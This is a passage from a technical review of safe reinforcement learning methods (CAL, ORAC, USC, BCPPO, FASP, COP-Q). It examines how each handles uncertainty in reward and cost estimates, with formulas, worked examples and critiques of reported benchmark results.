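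Wu and colleagues argue that an error in the cost estimate does more harm than an equal error in the reward estimate. If every reward estimate is 10 too high, the best action still has the highest estimate. But the cost estimate has to be accurate in absolute terms, because the multiplier update compares it with the limit. If the limit is 25, the true cost is 27 and the estimate is 24, $\lambda$ falls even though the policy is exceeding the limit. This argument supports more caution toward the cost than toward the reward only when reward errors preserve the ranking of actions. The errors in the table vary from action to action, so they can change the ranking.

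### What the signs mean

In the penalised estimates introduced earlier, $\mu_R-\beta_R\sigma_R$ for the reward and $\mu_C+\beta_C\sigma_C$ for the cost, both multiples can be positive, zero or negative.

| $\beta_R$ | $\beta_C$ | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| positive | positive | Avoids actions with uncertain reward or cost |
| zero | positive | Avoids actions with uncertain cost only |
| negative | positive | Tries actions with uncertain reward if their cost is well known |
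| negative | negative | Tries actions with uncertain reward or cost |

The remaining combination, pessimism about reward and optimism about cost, is hard to justify because it would draw the agent to actions with uncertain cost and reliable but ordinary reward.

### A cautious cost estimate that relaxes with data

The algorithm of Wu and colleagues, Conservative Augmented Lagrangian (CAL), trains four to six cost critics. It uses $\mu_C+\beta_C\sigma_C$ to update both the policy and the multiplier, with $\beta_C=0.5$ in all but one task.

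CAL also makes its reward estimate conservative by training two critics and taking the lower value, as WCSAC does. This amounts to $\beta_R=1$, twice the coefficient on cost, but the adjustments are closer in size because the estimates of two critics spread less on average than those of six. If each critic has an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation $s$, the average spread is $0.56s$ for the two reward critics and $0.87s$ for the six cost critics. CAL would then lower the reward estimate by $0.56s$ and raise the cost estimate by $0.43s$ on average.

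CAL also applies the two penalties at different points. The reward critics learn from targets that already contain the lower of the two estimates, so their pessimism builds up from step to step. Each cost critic learns from its own unpenalised prediction, and CAL adds the cost penalty only when it uses the estimates.

Caution about the cost shrinks the set of policies that appear to meet the limit, and the best policy may lie outside it. Wu and colleagues therefore want the penalty to fade as the critics improve. Their means is an augmented Lagrangian, which subtracts $\frac{\zeta}{2}(\hat J_C-d)^2$ from the usual objective, where $\hat J_C$ is the average cautious cost estimate and $\zeta$ sets the strength of the new term. (The term switches off when the cost is far enough below the limit.) In the policy update this has the same effect as replacing $\lambda$ with

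$$\tilde\lambda=\max\bigl(0,\ \lambda+\zeta\,(\hat J_C-d)\bigr).$$

With $\lambda=2$, $\zeta=0.1$ and a limit of 25, an estimated cost of 35 immediately raises the effective multiplier to 3, and an estimate of 15 lowers it to 1. The policy can therefore respond before $\lambda$ itself has adjusted.

Wu and colleagues prove that if $\zeta$ is large enough, the policy and the multiplier slow down near a locally optimal policy. The policy then keeps gathering data in the same region, so the critics' disagreement there falls, the penalty shrinks, and the policy can move closer to the true limit. On two example tasks, the disagreement fell towards zero and the cautious estimate approached the measured cost. The loss of reward caused by $\beta_C$ may therefore be temporary. A CVaR constraint on outcome randomness does not relax in this way, because the randomness remains however much data the agent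 collects.

On one of these tasks, a button-pressing task from Safety Gym, the cautious estimate did not exceed the true cost early in training. Costs are rare in that task, which makes them hard to learn. Critics trained on almost no costs can produce similar estimates that are all too low. The penalty depends on the differences between those estimates, so it then does little to correct them.

Wu and colleagues isolated the effect of caution about the cost by varying $\beta_C$ in CAL while leaving the reward critics unchanged. With no uncertainty penalty ($\beta_C=0$), the agent exceeded the cost limit much more often, and on two button tasks it never learned a policy that met the limit. Higher values generally lowered the cost, but the highest limited the reward. They did not vary $\beta_R$, so their results do not show whether the reward estimate also needs a penalty.

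Setting $\zeta=0$ caused severe oscillations that hurt both reward and safety, while a very large $\zeta$ slowed the growth of the reward. *CSPO* (2026), which proposes a different method, objects that augmented Lagrangians need a parameter tuned for each task, and that they use this parameter both to correct the policy and to update the multiplier, which can make the multiplier grow too fast and oscillate. CAL doesn't share the parameter in this way because its multiplier has its own step size. The objection about tuning does apply, since Wu and colleagues used $\zeta=10$ for most tasks, 100 for one and 1,000 for two.

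CAL learned faster than three off-policy competitors, including WCSAC, and broke the limits less often during training. It also made more updates per step of experience, usually 20. When Wu and colleagues gave the competitors more updates on two tasks, their rewards improved but their constraint satisfaction did not, so the extra updates do not explain why CAL broke the limits less often.

CAL was also tested on an advertising platform, where the policy bids for advertisement slots and has to meet each advertiser's target return on investment. The policy could change only once a week, so a bad one would have stayed in use for days. In the fourth week, CAL brought in normalised payments of 226 and missed the target in 17.3% of cases, compared with 96 and 19.5% for the best of the four competing methods.

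### Optimism while exploring

An agent penalized for unfamiliar actions may never gather the data that would remove the penalty. McCarthy and colleagues address this with Optimistic Risk-averse Actor-Critic (ORAC), which uses one policy to collect experience and trains another for deployment. As in WCSAC, the deployed policy learns to maximize mean reward subject to a CVaR limit on cost. The exploration policy is optimistic about both reward and cost.

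At each step, ORAC takes the mean of two reward critics and adds a multiple of their spread. Each of its cost critics predicts the quantiles of the future cost. ORAC averages the critics at every quantile, subtracts a multiple of their spread there, and computes the CVaR from the lowered quantiles. The result, $\hat Q_C$, still measures the cost of the worst outcomes, but it is optimistic because it is lower than the critics' average prediction for those outcomes. Both $\beta_R$ and $\beta_C$ are negative in the notation above, whereas McCarthy and colleagues put the signs into the formulas and report positive multiples.

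ORAC then adjusts the multiplier to

$$\bar\lambda=\max\bigl(0,\ \lambda-(d-\hat Q_C)\bigr),$$

which is CAL's formula with $\zeta=1$, applied to a single action. Suppose two critics predict tail costs of 20 and 40, the limit is 25 and $\lambda=6$. With a multiple of 1, the optimistic estimate is 20 and the multiplier drops to 1. A pessimistic estimate of 40 would have raised it to 21.

Finally, ORAC shifts the average action of the deployed policy in the direction that most improves the optimistic reward minus $\bar\lambda$ times the optimistic cost. A bound limits how far the shifted policy can be from the deployed one, and it tightens to zero by the end of training. The shifted policy's experience goes into the store from which the deployed policy learns, so optimism affects the data but not how ORAC evaluates the final policy.

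#### The guarded maze

The problem is clear in GuardedMaze, a small maze from *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*. The agent loses 1 point for each of its first 32 steps and gains 16 at the goal. The short path passes a post that costs 2 when unguarded and 20 when guarded. The long path always costs 4. McCarthy and colleagues set the limit at 5 and the tail fraction at $q=0.05$.

If the guard is there in 15% of runs, the short path has a mean cost of 4.7, so it satisfies a limit on the mean. But its CVaR is 20, so a risk-averse agent should take the long path. WCSAC often took neither, which McCarthy and colleagues attribute to overestimates of the long path's cost. An overestimate of more than 1 is enough to make the long path appear to exceed the limit, and an agent that stops taking that path cannot correct its estimate.

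| Probability of a guard | Agent | Runs that found the long path | Average training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | WCSAC | 60% | 308,000 |
| 15% | ORAC | 100% | 230,000 |
| 10% | WCSAC | 30% | 425,000 |
| 10% | ORAC | 80% | 263,000 |

Each setting had ten runs. SAC-Lagrangian, which limits the mean cost, took the short path every time. The averages count a failed run as 500,000 steps, the full length of training. Among successful runs, WCSAC needed about 180,000 steps at 15% and 250,000 at 10%, while ORAC needed 230,000 at 15% and about 204,000 at 10%. ORAC's main advantage is therefore that it fails less often, though at 15% its successful runs were slower than WCSAC's.

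The maze result shows that caution can hinder exploration. It is not evidence that sharing one level of risk aversion between reward and cost does harm, because both agents already treat the two separately, using the mean for the reward and the same CVaR limit for the cost. A designer who replaced a shared level with WCSAC's separate levels would still have had an agent that got stuck.

#### Larger tasks

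McCarthy and colleagues trained ten agents per setting in Safety-Gymnasium, with a cost limit of 10. They changed how WCSAC computes CVaR because the original version can fail to meet its risk constraint in complex tasks. CVaR here is computed at the same $q$ used to train the agent.

| Task | $q$ | Reward, WCSAC | Reward, ORAC | CVaR, WCSAC | CVaR, ORAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 0.5 | 33.8 | 34.2 | 8.7 | 8.9 |
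| PointGoal1 | 0.25 | 32.1 | 32.8 | 10.6 | 10.0 |
| PointButton1 | 0.5 | 14.2 | 13.9 | 11.9 | 9.6 |
| PointButton1 | 0.25 | 10.1 | 11.2 | 11.4 | 12.7 |

The differences in reward are smaller than the variation between runs, which is up to 3.7 points. ORAC's clearest gain is on PointButton1 at $q=0.5$, where it met the limit and WCSAC did not.

In CityLearn, an agent controls a simulated building and has to keep the temperature comfortable, reduce demand on the grid and prepare the battery for rare power cuts. With $q=0.05$ and a limit of 720, both risk-averse agents met the CVaR limit, at about 700. ORAC had a reward of −1,299, compared with −1,418 for WCSAC, and spent a smaller share of time outside the comfort range during power cuts (0.65, compared with 0.70). SAC-Lagrangian had a reward of −606 but exceeded the limit even on average. Exploration thus accounts for about 120 of the 810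 points between WCSAC and SAC-Lagrangian.

McCarthy and colleagues also varied the two multiples on PointButton1 at $q=0.5$:

| Optimism about reward | Optimism about cost | Reward | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 14.0 | 14.3 |
| 4 | 1 | 13.9 | 9.6 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 13.8 | 10.3 |
| 2 | 1 | 13.6 | 11.7 |
| 5 | 1 | 14.0 | 13.5 |

The reward hardly changed across settings, and only the default (4 and 1) met the cost limit. Raising the optimism about cost from 0.5 to 1 made the final policy safer, possibly because the agent collected more useful experience about uncertain costs. But the non-default settings had only four runs each, and the default that the paper recommends is also the best setting on this task. No run removed one kind of optimism while keeping the other, so the experiment cannot show whether optimism about reward or about cost improved the agents' results in the maze.

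ORAC does not guarantee safety during exploration. In *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026) try to limit unsafe exploration with a method called COX-Q. Actions with higher expected reward often have higher costs too, so the two objectives can conflict when the agent explores. COX-Q resolves these conflicts directly in action space, and uses the cost incurred during training to adjust how far exploration may depart from the current policy. It combines optimistic exploration with conservative value estimates like those in CAL. On speed-limited, navigation and driving tasks, Li, Kooij and Spaan report high sample efficiency, controlled costs during data collection and test safety competitive with other methods.

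### Caution that varies between actions

A single $\beta_C$ applies to every action, although its effect grows with the critics' disagreement. Some methods go further and raise all cost estimates to be safe. *Safe But Not Sorry* (Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2026) identifies this as a problem in itself. If a critic assigns a high cost to every action, the cost hardly changes from one action to the next, so it cannot show which way to adjust the policy.

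The Uncertain Safety Critic (USC) calculates an uncertainty score $u$ for each stored action. The score measures how much that example could still change the critic's parameters, given the other examples in the batch. The critic's training includes a term that raises the predicted cost of the stored action relative to randomly chosen ones. USC weights this term by $\log(1+u)$, and doubles the weight if the predicted cost is above the batch average. An action with $u=0.1$ has a weight of about 0.1, while a costly action with $u=10$ has a weight of 4.8.

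A refinement step then picks the most uncertain examples and gives each an artificial target, interpolated from nearby examples that the critic is confident about. Without this step, the rewards were similar on most tasks but the costs were higher, for instance 8.02 instead of 6.32 on CarButton2.

Bethell and colleagues summarise the results as about 40% fewer safety violations and an 83% smaller error in the cost gradient, the signal that tells the policy which way is safer. Both figures depend on the baseline. The first matches a comparison on CarButton1 with an agent that has no constraint at all, whose cost of 9.50 USC reduced to 6.01. The second compares USC with an ordinary safety critic on CarGoal2, where the error fell from 0.58 to 0.10. The comparison that bears on excessive caution is with a critic that is conservative everywhere:

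| Task | Reward, conservative | Reward, USC | Cost, conservative | Cost, USC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarGoal1 | 6.56 | 6.55 | 1.03 | 0.96 |
| CarGoal2 | 8.65 | 8.84 | 5.28 | 5.05 |
| CarButton1 | 5.48 | 6.38 | 5.57 | 6.01 |
| CarButton2 | 6.45 | 7.69 | 6.49 | 6.32 |
| FetchReach | −1.53 | 3.92 | 3.91 | 3.20 |
| HalfCheetah | 4.13 | 3.76 | 2.71 | 0.20 |

USC had a higher reward in four tasks and a lower cost in five, although many differences are within the reported spreads. On CarGoal2, the conservative critic's gradient error was 1.95, more than three times the ordinary critic's. Since USC changes only the cost critic, these gains suggest that some of the reward lost to caution is lost because the agent is cautious about cost in the wrong places. Making the reward estimate less conservative would not recover that reward.

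*BCPPO* also applies caution to the cost alone. It extends PPO with five cost critics and updates the policy with

$$\mathrm{norm}(A_R)-\lambda\,\mathrm{norm}\bigl(A_C+\beta\,h\,\sigma_C\bigr).$$

Here $A_R$ and $A_C$ measure how much more reward or cost an action brings than is usual in its state, and norm rescales each part to mean zero and variance one. The constant $h$ comes from a formula for pricing stock options. With the default settings, $h$ is about 0.014 and $\beta=0.15$, so the method adds roughly 0.002 standard deviations to the cost, compared with 0.5 for CAL.

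Because $\lambda$ multiplies the whole second part, the penalty is zero whenever $\lambda=0$. On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, $\lambda$ was above zero in only 0.1% of recorded updates, so the penalty can hardly explain the results there.

The main experiment compared seven methods on five tasks, with five runs of each method per task. No competitor had both a higher average return and a lower average CVaR than BCPPO on any task. A very cautious agent can meet this modest standard even with a poor return. For example, on the one-legged Hopper robot, BCPPO had a return of 773 and a CVaR of 0.013, while a standard Lagrangian version of PPO had 3,498 and 0.099.

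Removing the penalty had mixed effects. The full method had a better return on one navigation task, a lower CVaR on another, and a better average return and CVaR on Hopper, with large variation between runs. Reversing the sign, so that disagreement earned a bonus, raised the CVaR on the navigation tasks. This does not contradict ORAC, which uses its optimistic policy for exploration and deploys a different one. BCPPO explores with the same policy it deploys, so a bonus for uncertainty also affects the deployed policy's behaviour.

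BCPPO also provides some evidence that disagreement between critics reflects missing data. The researchers removed a region from the training data, retrained the critics and tested whether disagreement could identify the missing region. Disagreement identified the region better after this removal than after they removed the same amount of data at random. The score for telling the regions apart, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, was higher by 0.17 in one comparison and 0.10 in another.

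### Learning from a fixed set of data

The usual argument for leaving the reward unpenalised, that experience will correct the errors, does not apply in offline reinforcement learning. The agent has only a fixed set of recorded runs, so if it overestimates the reward of an action that the data do not contain, it cannot try the action and correct the estimate.

*Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (Tao, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) therefore penalises both critics. Its method, FASP, first scores each recorded action by the largest discounted cost in the steps that follow, so that an action counts as unsafe if it leads to a collision some steps later. It then trains a generative model on the recorded actions and uses it to produce artificial ones, some that a classifier labels unsafe and others unlike any in the data. For these artificial actions, the average cost estimate must be at least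 $\epsilon_C$ and the average reward estimate at most $\epsilon_R$.

Tao and colleagues add the reward penalty because the cost penalty may not be enough. An unsafe action may have a very high estimated reward, or the cost critic's estimate for an unfamiliar action may still be wrong. The problem is worse when the multiplier $\lambda$ on the cost is small. If an unfamiliar action has an inflated reward of 100 and a cost of 30, and a safe one has a reward of 60 and a cost of 10, the agent prefers the unfamiliar action at any $\lambda$ below 2. Because $\lambda$ falls when the policy appears to be within its limit, raising the cost estimate has less and less influence, while lowering the reward estimate works at every $\lambda$.

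#### The cost floor

The floor $\epsilon_C$ is the same number as the policy's cost limit, so an action at the floor looks at least as costly as the limit allows. To enforce it, FASP uses a multiplier $\lambda_C$ of its own, separate from the policy's. Minimising the critic's error together with this constraint changes each update of the cost estimate to

$$\hat Q_C\leftarrow \mathcal{T}\hat Q_C+\frac{\lambda_C}{2}\cdot\frac{p_{\mathrm{gen}}(s,a)}{p_{\mathrm{data}}(s,a)},$$

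where $\mathcal{T}\hat Q_C$ is the ordinary target and the fraction compares how often an action occurs among the artificial examples and in the data. With $\lambda_C=2$, an action that is equally common in both gains 1 at each update, and an action ten times rarer in the data gains 10. The additions carry over from later states to earlier ones, so with a discount factor of 0.99 a constant gain of 1 eventually raises the estimate by 100. Tao and colleagues calculate how large $\lambda_C$ has to be for the estimates to reach the floor. Their proof divides by the frequency in the data and assumes that it is positive, although for a truly unfamiliar action it is zero.

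#### The reward ceiling

The ceiling has to be low enough that every unsafe action looks worse than every safe one. Tao and colleagues assume that an unsafe action leads to an unsafe state within $H$ steps. At best, it earns the highest reward $r_{\max}$ until then and $\epsilon_R$ per step afterwards. A safe action earns at least the lowest reward $r_{\min}$ for ever. The unsafe action is therefore worse if

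$$r_{\max}(1-\gamma^{H})+\epsilon_R\,\gamma^{H}<r_{\min},\qquad\text{or}\qquad \epsilon_R<r_{\max}-\frac{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H}}.$$

With rewards between 0 and 1, $\gamma=0.99$ and $H=14$, the ceiling is −0.15. If danger can take 100 steps to appear, the ceiling drops to −1.73, because the agent has longer to collect rewards beforehand. The derivation treats $\epsilon_R$ as a reward per step, but in training FASP applies it to the critic's estimate of total reward. For the guarantee to hold when $\epsilon_R$ is applied this way, the ceiling at $H=14$ would have to be about −15.

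FASP is pessimistic about both reward and cost but sets each penalty by its own rule. Penalties of equal strength would make little sense here, because the cost floor depends on the cost limit, while the reward ceiling depends on the range of rewards and on how long danger takes to appear.

#### Results with fixed data

On nine simulated tasks, FASP averaged a normalised reward of 0.72 and a cost of 0.08, below the cost limit of 1. The Constrained Decision Transformer, which predicts actions from a desired reward and cost, had a slightly higher reward of 0.74, but its cost of 1.11 exceeded the limit. Another safe method, FISOR, had a reward of 0.48 and a cost of 0.25. These averages come from three training runs per task.

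The experiments do not test the method without the reward penalty, so they cannot show how much that penalty contributes. Tao and colleagues varied the threshold score above which an action counts as unsafe. On AntVelocity, lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 reduced the reward from 0.83 to 0.41 and the cost from 0.07 to zero, and at 0.1 the reward was also zero. But a lower threshold adds unsafe examples to the training of both critics, so either penalty could have caused the drop in reward.

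## When errors in reward and cost estimates are correlated

Errors in the reward and cost estimates can be correlated, but the penalties in the previous section treat them separately. If a critic overestimates how fast a robot will move, it may overestimate both the robot's progress and its danger. COP-Q, a preprint that Li and colleagues released in June 2026, uses this correlation to set the level of caution toward the reward. Its formulas are easiest to follow with cost replaced by a safety value, where higher is better.

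### Two bad errors at once

Suppose one critic predicts a safety value of 10 and a reward of 30 for an action, and another predicts 6 and 38. Taking the lower estimate of each quantity gives 6 and 30, a combination that neither critic predicts. These sum to 36, which is lower than either critic's total (40 and 44).

An agent could instead add each critic's safety and reward estimates and use the critic with the lower total. This selects the first critic, even though its safety estimate of 10 is the higher of the two. Li and colleagues argue that separate lower bounds slow learning when the errors are negatively correlated, while a lower bound on the total can leave the safety estimate too high.

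The correlation determines how likely two bad errors are to coincide. If the errors are normally distributed and uncorrelated, the probability that both true values lie at least one standard deviation below their estimates is 2.5%. It falls to 0.4% at a correlation of −0.5 and rises to 6.3% at +0.5. Separate lower bounds subtract the same amounts in all three cases.

Planning with uncertain models has an older version of this problem. In *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice*, Mannor, Mebel and Xu (2012) object that robust methods usually plan for the worst case in every state at once, which rarely happens. They cap the number of states that can deviate from the expected model. For example, if each of 100 states deviates independently with probability 0.02, their bound implies that at most six deviate, with probability at least 95%. A policy robust to six deviations is then very likely to be robust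 enough.

The ceiling on deviations can make planning harder. If the environment's deviations are fixed in advance, finding the best policy is NP-hard in general, so no fast algorithm is known. For the case where deviations occur during the run and the agent observes each one, Mannor and colleagues add the number of remaining deviations to the state and work backwards from the last step. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* still describes this as a popular model.

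The earlier example of a car with both a weak motor and worn brakes combines worst cases across objectives, just as these robust methods combine them across states. COP-Q handles the overlap between objectives by estimating a correlation instead of limiting the number of faults.

### From an ellipse to two penalties

Each COP-Q critic is a neural network with two outputs, one for safety and one for reward. For a given action, the algorithm computes the mean $\mu$ of the critics' predictions and their covariance matrix

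$$\Sigma=\begin{pmatrix}\sigma_S^2 & \rho\,\sigma_S\sigma_R\\ \rho\,\sigma_S\sigma_R & \sigma_R^2\end{pmatrix},$$

where $\sigma_S$ and $\sigma_R$ are the spreads (standard deviations) of the safety and reward predictions and $\rho$ is their correlation. It treats the predictions as a joint normal distribution. *BCPPO* makes a similar approximation for its cost critics alone.

With one objective, a confidence level gives an interval around the mean. With two, it gives an ellipse, the set of points $Q$ for which

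$$(Q-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(Q-\mu)=\beta^2.$$

The setting $\beta$ controls the size of the ellipse, which contains 39% of the distribution at $\beta=1$ and 12% at $\beta=0.5$. By comparison, the interval within one standard deviation of the mean contains 68% for a single objective.

Subtracting one standard deviation from each estimate separately gives a point outside the $\beta=1$ ellipse. If $\rho=0$, the point lies on the $\beta=1.41$ ellipse. If $\rho=-0.5$, it lies on the $\beta=2$ ellipse, which contains 86% of the distribution, so the same two deductions give a more extreme joint prediction than when $\rho=0$.

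COP-Q picks a point on its own ellipse:

$$Q'=\mu-\beta L u,\qquad L=\begin{pmatrix}\sigma_S & 0\\ \rho\,\sigma_R & \sigma_R\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\end{pmatrix}.$$

The vector $u=(u_S,u_R)$ contains the weights of safety and reward in the agent's objective, scaled so that their squares add up to 1. The matrix $L$ is the Cholesky factor of the covariance, the lower-triangular matrix with positive diagonal entries for which $LL^\top=\Sigma$. Because its top right entry is zero, the safety penalty depends only on the safety spread. The reward penalty also depends on the correlation:

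$$\text{safety: }\ \beta\,u_S\,\sigma_S,\qquad \text{reward: }\ \beta\,\sigma_R\left(u_S\,\rho+u_R\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\right).$$

For example, if the safety spread is 1, the reward spread is 4, the correlation is −0.5, $\beta=1$ and both weights are 0.71, the safety penalty is 0.71. If the safety value is 0.71 below its mean, the expected reward is 1.41 above its mean because the correlation is negative. The remaining reward spread is 3.46, and COP-Q subtracts 0.71 times this spread, or 2.45. The net reward penalty is therefore 2.45 − 1.41 = 1.04.

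| Correlation | Separate bounds: safety, reward | Spread of the total | COP-Q: safety, reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1, 4 | 3.61 | 0.71, 1.04 |
| 0 | 1, 4 | 4.12 | 0.71, 2.83 |
| +0.5 | 1, 4 | 4.58 | 0.71, 3.86 |

The separate bounds subtract 5 from the total, which is more than one standard deviation of the total at every correlation in the table. A lower bound on the total subtracts exactly one standard deviation. At a correlation of −0.5, COP-Q subtracts only 1.74, about half a standard deviation, so it removes much more than the double counting.

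The ordering of the objectives matters as much as the correlation. If reward came first, the penalties at a correlation of −0.5 would be 0.26 for safety and 2.83 for reward. A symmetric matrix square root, which puts neither objective first, gives 0.36 and 2.52. All three pairs of penalties give points on the same ellipse. The correlation allows a smaller deduction, and the choice of matrix factor determines which objective it applies to.

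With equal weights, the reward penalty reaches zero at a correlation of about −0.71. At correlations below that, it becomes a bonus, so the agent values the reward above the critics' average prediction. At −0.9, the bonus in the example would be 1.31.

The critics learn from targets that already contain the penalties. If $z$ is the pair of immediate signals for safety and reward, the target is

$$y=z+\gamma\,(\mu-\beta L u),$$

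with $\mu$ and $L$ computed at the next state and action. COP-Q extends soft actor-critic, whose bonus for randomness enters the reward part only. As with CAL's reward critics, the pessimism can therefore build up from step to step, which BCPPO avoids by applying its penalty only when it updates the policy. COP-Q also uses the penalised estimates there, weighting them by $u$ and favouring actions with a high total.

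### The sign for costs

In constrained tasks the first output is a cost, so higher is worse. Li and colleagues keep the same formula and use the weights $(-\lambda,1)$, again scaled to length 1. The estimates become

$$\mu_C+\frac{\beta\lambda\sigma_C}{\sqrt{1+\lambda^2}},\qquad \mu_R-\frac{\beta\sigma_R\left(\sqrt{1-\rho^2}-\lambda\rho\right)}{\sqrt{1+\lambda^2}},$$

where $\rho$ is now the correlation between the reward and cost predictions. The cost estimate rises, as it should. But a negative correlation now makes the reward penalty larger. With the spreads from the example and $\lambda=1$, the reward penalty is 3.86 at a correlation of −0.5 and 1.04 at +0.5, the reverse of the earlier result.

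This reversal occurs because the two harmful errors are now a reward below its estimate and a cost above its estimate, which tend to coincide when the errors in the two estimates are negatively correlated. Positive correlation makes them less likely to coincide, so separate bounds on reward and cost are too cautious.

Li and colleagues explain their results by saying that COP-Q helps most when reward and safety are negatively correlated, and they report mostly negative correlations for the constrained tasks. The paper does not state whether they computed these correlations with the cost itself or with its sign reversed. If they reversed the sign, the explanation fits the formula. If they used the cost itself, COP-Q was more cautious about the reward in the same tasks where they credit it with being less cautious.

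In the Safe Velocity task, the cost is the robot's speed and the reward includes its forward speed, so a critic that overestimates speed would overestimate both. Errors in the estimates of reward and of the cost itself should then be positively correlated, but the reported correlation for one robot is −0.39. This suggests that the sign is reversed, but it does not settle the question, because the critics may also make errors about falls and energy use, which affect only the reward.

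Here too, a shared $\beta$ does not mean equal caution, because the penalties change with $\lambda$. The table gives the penalties for $\beta=1$, a cost spread of 1 and a reward spread of 4. The correlations are with the cost itself, and a negative penalty is a bonus.

| $\lambda$ | Cost penalty | Reward penalty, $\rho=-0.5$ | Reward penalty, $\rho=0$ | Reward penalty, $\rho=+0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
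| 0 | 0 | 3.46 | 4.00 | 3.46 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 3.86 | 2.83 | 1.04 |
| 4 | 0.97 | 2.78 | 0.97 | −1.10 |

At $\lambda=0$ all the caution applies to the reward, and it shifts towards the cost as $\lambda$ rises. The designer therefore does not directly choose how much caution applies to each.

### Falls, speed limits and hazards

The first experiment used four simulated robots whose training runs ended when they fell. Li and colleagues compared COP-Q with three baselines. The independent baseline has separate pairs of critics for safety and reward and takes the lower estimate from each pair. The conservative baseline also takes the lower estimate of each objective, but each of its two critics predicts both values. The scalarised baseline uses the same kind of critics but takes both estimates from the one with the lower total.

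The table shows the number of falls in 1,000 test episodes, averaged over ten training runs. The last column is the average correlation between the safety and reward estimates, measured until COP-Q reached 80% of its highest return.

| Robot | Conservative | Independent | Scalarised | COP-Q | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 19 | 16 | 253 | 7 | −0.13 |
| Walker2d | 88 | 19 | 62 | 13 | −0.07 |
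| Ant | 21 | 22 | 31 | 23 | −0.05 |
| Humanoid | 970 | 912 | 968 | 31 | −0.41 |

With the humanoid, the baselines fell in more than 90% of episodes, so they had not learned to keep it upright within the available training, whereas COP-Q had. On the other robots, COP-Q was close to the best baseline. The hopper's counts of 7 and 16 have standard deviations of 6 and 9 across training runs, and the four-legged ant fell about equally often with three of the four methods.

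The scalarised baseline learned quickly on the hopper and walker2d but fell more often than COP-Q. On the hopper, its standard deviation of 227 was almost as large as its mean, so some training runs must have gone much worse than others. These results agree with the argument that pessimism about the total does not guarantee pessimism about safety.

The network design also matters. The conservative and independent baselines follow the same rule for their penalties, but on walker2d the conservative baseline fell 88 times and the independent baseline fell 19 times. Having one network predict both values made a larger difference on that task than switching from the independent baseline to COP-Q.

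The safety signal in this experiment is unusual because it combines survival with forward speed, while the reward is only the negative of the energy used. Being less cautious about reward therefore means being less cautious about energy use. The experiment supports the idea that a robot can learn to walk sooner when its critics are less pessimistic about energy use, but it does not test a conflict between speed and safety.

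In the constrained tasks, unsafe events do not end the run. Safe Velocity uses the same four robots and limits their expected speed. SAC-Lagrangian with a single cost critic exceeded the limit on the hopper, walker2d and ant. CAL and a version of SAC-Lagrangian with a cautious cost estimate were safer but learned more slowly, especially on the hopper and humanoid. COP-Q improved the return without reducing safety. The reported correlations were −0.27 for the hopper, 0.11 for walker2d, 0.04 for the ant and −0.39 for the humanoid.

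In Safe Navigation, two simulated robots had to reach goals or press buttons among fixed and moving hazards, with a cost limit of 10 per 400-step run. Li and colleagues trained each method six times per task. CAL and the cautious version of SAC-Lagrangian ended with almost no cost but much lower returns than COP-Q, which stayed within the cost limit. ORAC's return was comparable to COP-Q's in three of the four tasks. The reported correlations were between −0.09 and −0.25. The paper presents the results for both sets of constrained tasks as training curves.

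### Unequal caution or correlation?

Besides using correlation, COP-Q differs from the conservative baseline by putting safety first, scaling the weights and using more critics. No experiment sets the covariance to zero with everything else unchanged, and none compares COP-Q with a fixed pair of unequal penalties. The main evidence that correlation matters is that COP-Q's advantage was largest on the humanoid, which had the most negative correlation in both sets of locomotion tasks. But the humanoid was also the hardest robot to keep upright with the baselines, so any change that sped up learning might have helped most there.

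The two explanations are harder to separate because COP-Q uses only three critics, the minimum for estimating a covariance for two objectives. Three predictions give a very poor estimate of a correlation. If the critics' reward and cost errors are normally distributed and uncorrelated, the estimated correlation is still above 0.9 or below −0.9 for 29% of actions. For 25% of actions it is below −0.71, where equal weights turn the reward penalty into a bonus.

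These estimation errors do not cancel out. In the penalty formula, the term $u_S\,\rho$ averages to zero when the true correlation is zero, but the term $u_R\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$ shrinks whether the estimate is too high or too low. Let $s$ be the standard deviation of a single critic's error for the objective in question. With $\beta=1$ and equal weights, the average penalties are:

| True correlation | Safety penalty | Reward penalty |
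|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0.51s$ | $0.33s$ |
| −0.25 | $0.51s$ | $0.19s$ |
| −0.5 | $0.51s$ | $0.03s$ |

The conservative baseline takes the lower of two critics' estimates, which subtracts an average of $0.56s$ from each objective regardless of the correlation. COP-Q is thus almost as conservative about safety as the baseline, and considerably less conservative about reward even when the errors are uncorrelated. At a correlation of −0.5, it subtracts almost nothing from the reward on average. A designer could get nearly the same average by fixing $\beta_R$ close to zero, without modeling the correlation. A fixed $\beta_R$ would not adjust from one action to another, but the experiments do not show whether that adjustment helps.

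The navigation results have another possible explanation. Li and colleagues set $\beta=0.5$ for these tasks, half the value they used for locomotion. If the errors are uncorrelated, COP-Q then adds at most $0.36s$ to the cost on average and subtracts at most $0.23s$ from the reward, whatever the multiplier. For CAL, the figures from the previous section are $0.43s$ and $0.56s$. COP-Q would therefore be less cautious than CAL about both objectives even without a correlation, which could help explain why CAL left most of its cost budget unused. In this comparison, every off-policy method also made one update per step of experience, whereas CAL usually makes 20.

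Li and colleagues tested one condition in which they expected COP-Q to perform poorly. They repeated the first experiment with survival as the only safety signal and forward speed moved into the reward. COP-Q was then no safer than the independent baseline, and its training was particularly unstable on the hopper and humanoid.

They attribute this to the small safety spread that a nearly constant signal produces. When that spread is much smaller than the reward spread, small errors in the covariance can become large errors in $L$. In the example with spreads of 1 and 4 and a correlation of −0.5, their upper bound on the error in $L$ is 4.7% for a 1% error in the covariance. With a safety spread of 0.1 instead of 1, the bound is 46%.

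Making forward speed part of the reward may also have contributed. COP-Q's smaller reward penalty had previously made it less cautious about energy use. With the new reward, the smaller penalty also made it less cautious about speed, and a robot that overestimates the value of speed may fall more often. COP-Q performed well in Safe Navigation, where costs are also sparse, so sparse safety signals do not always cause the problem.

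## Several constraints and a shared failure budget

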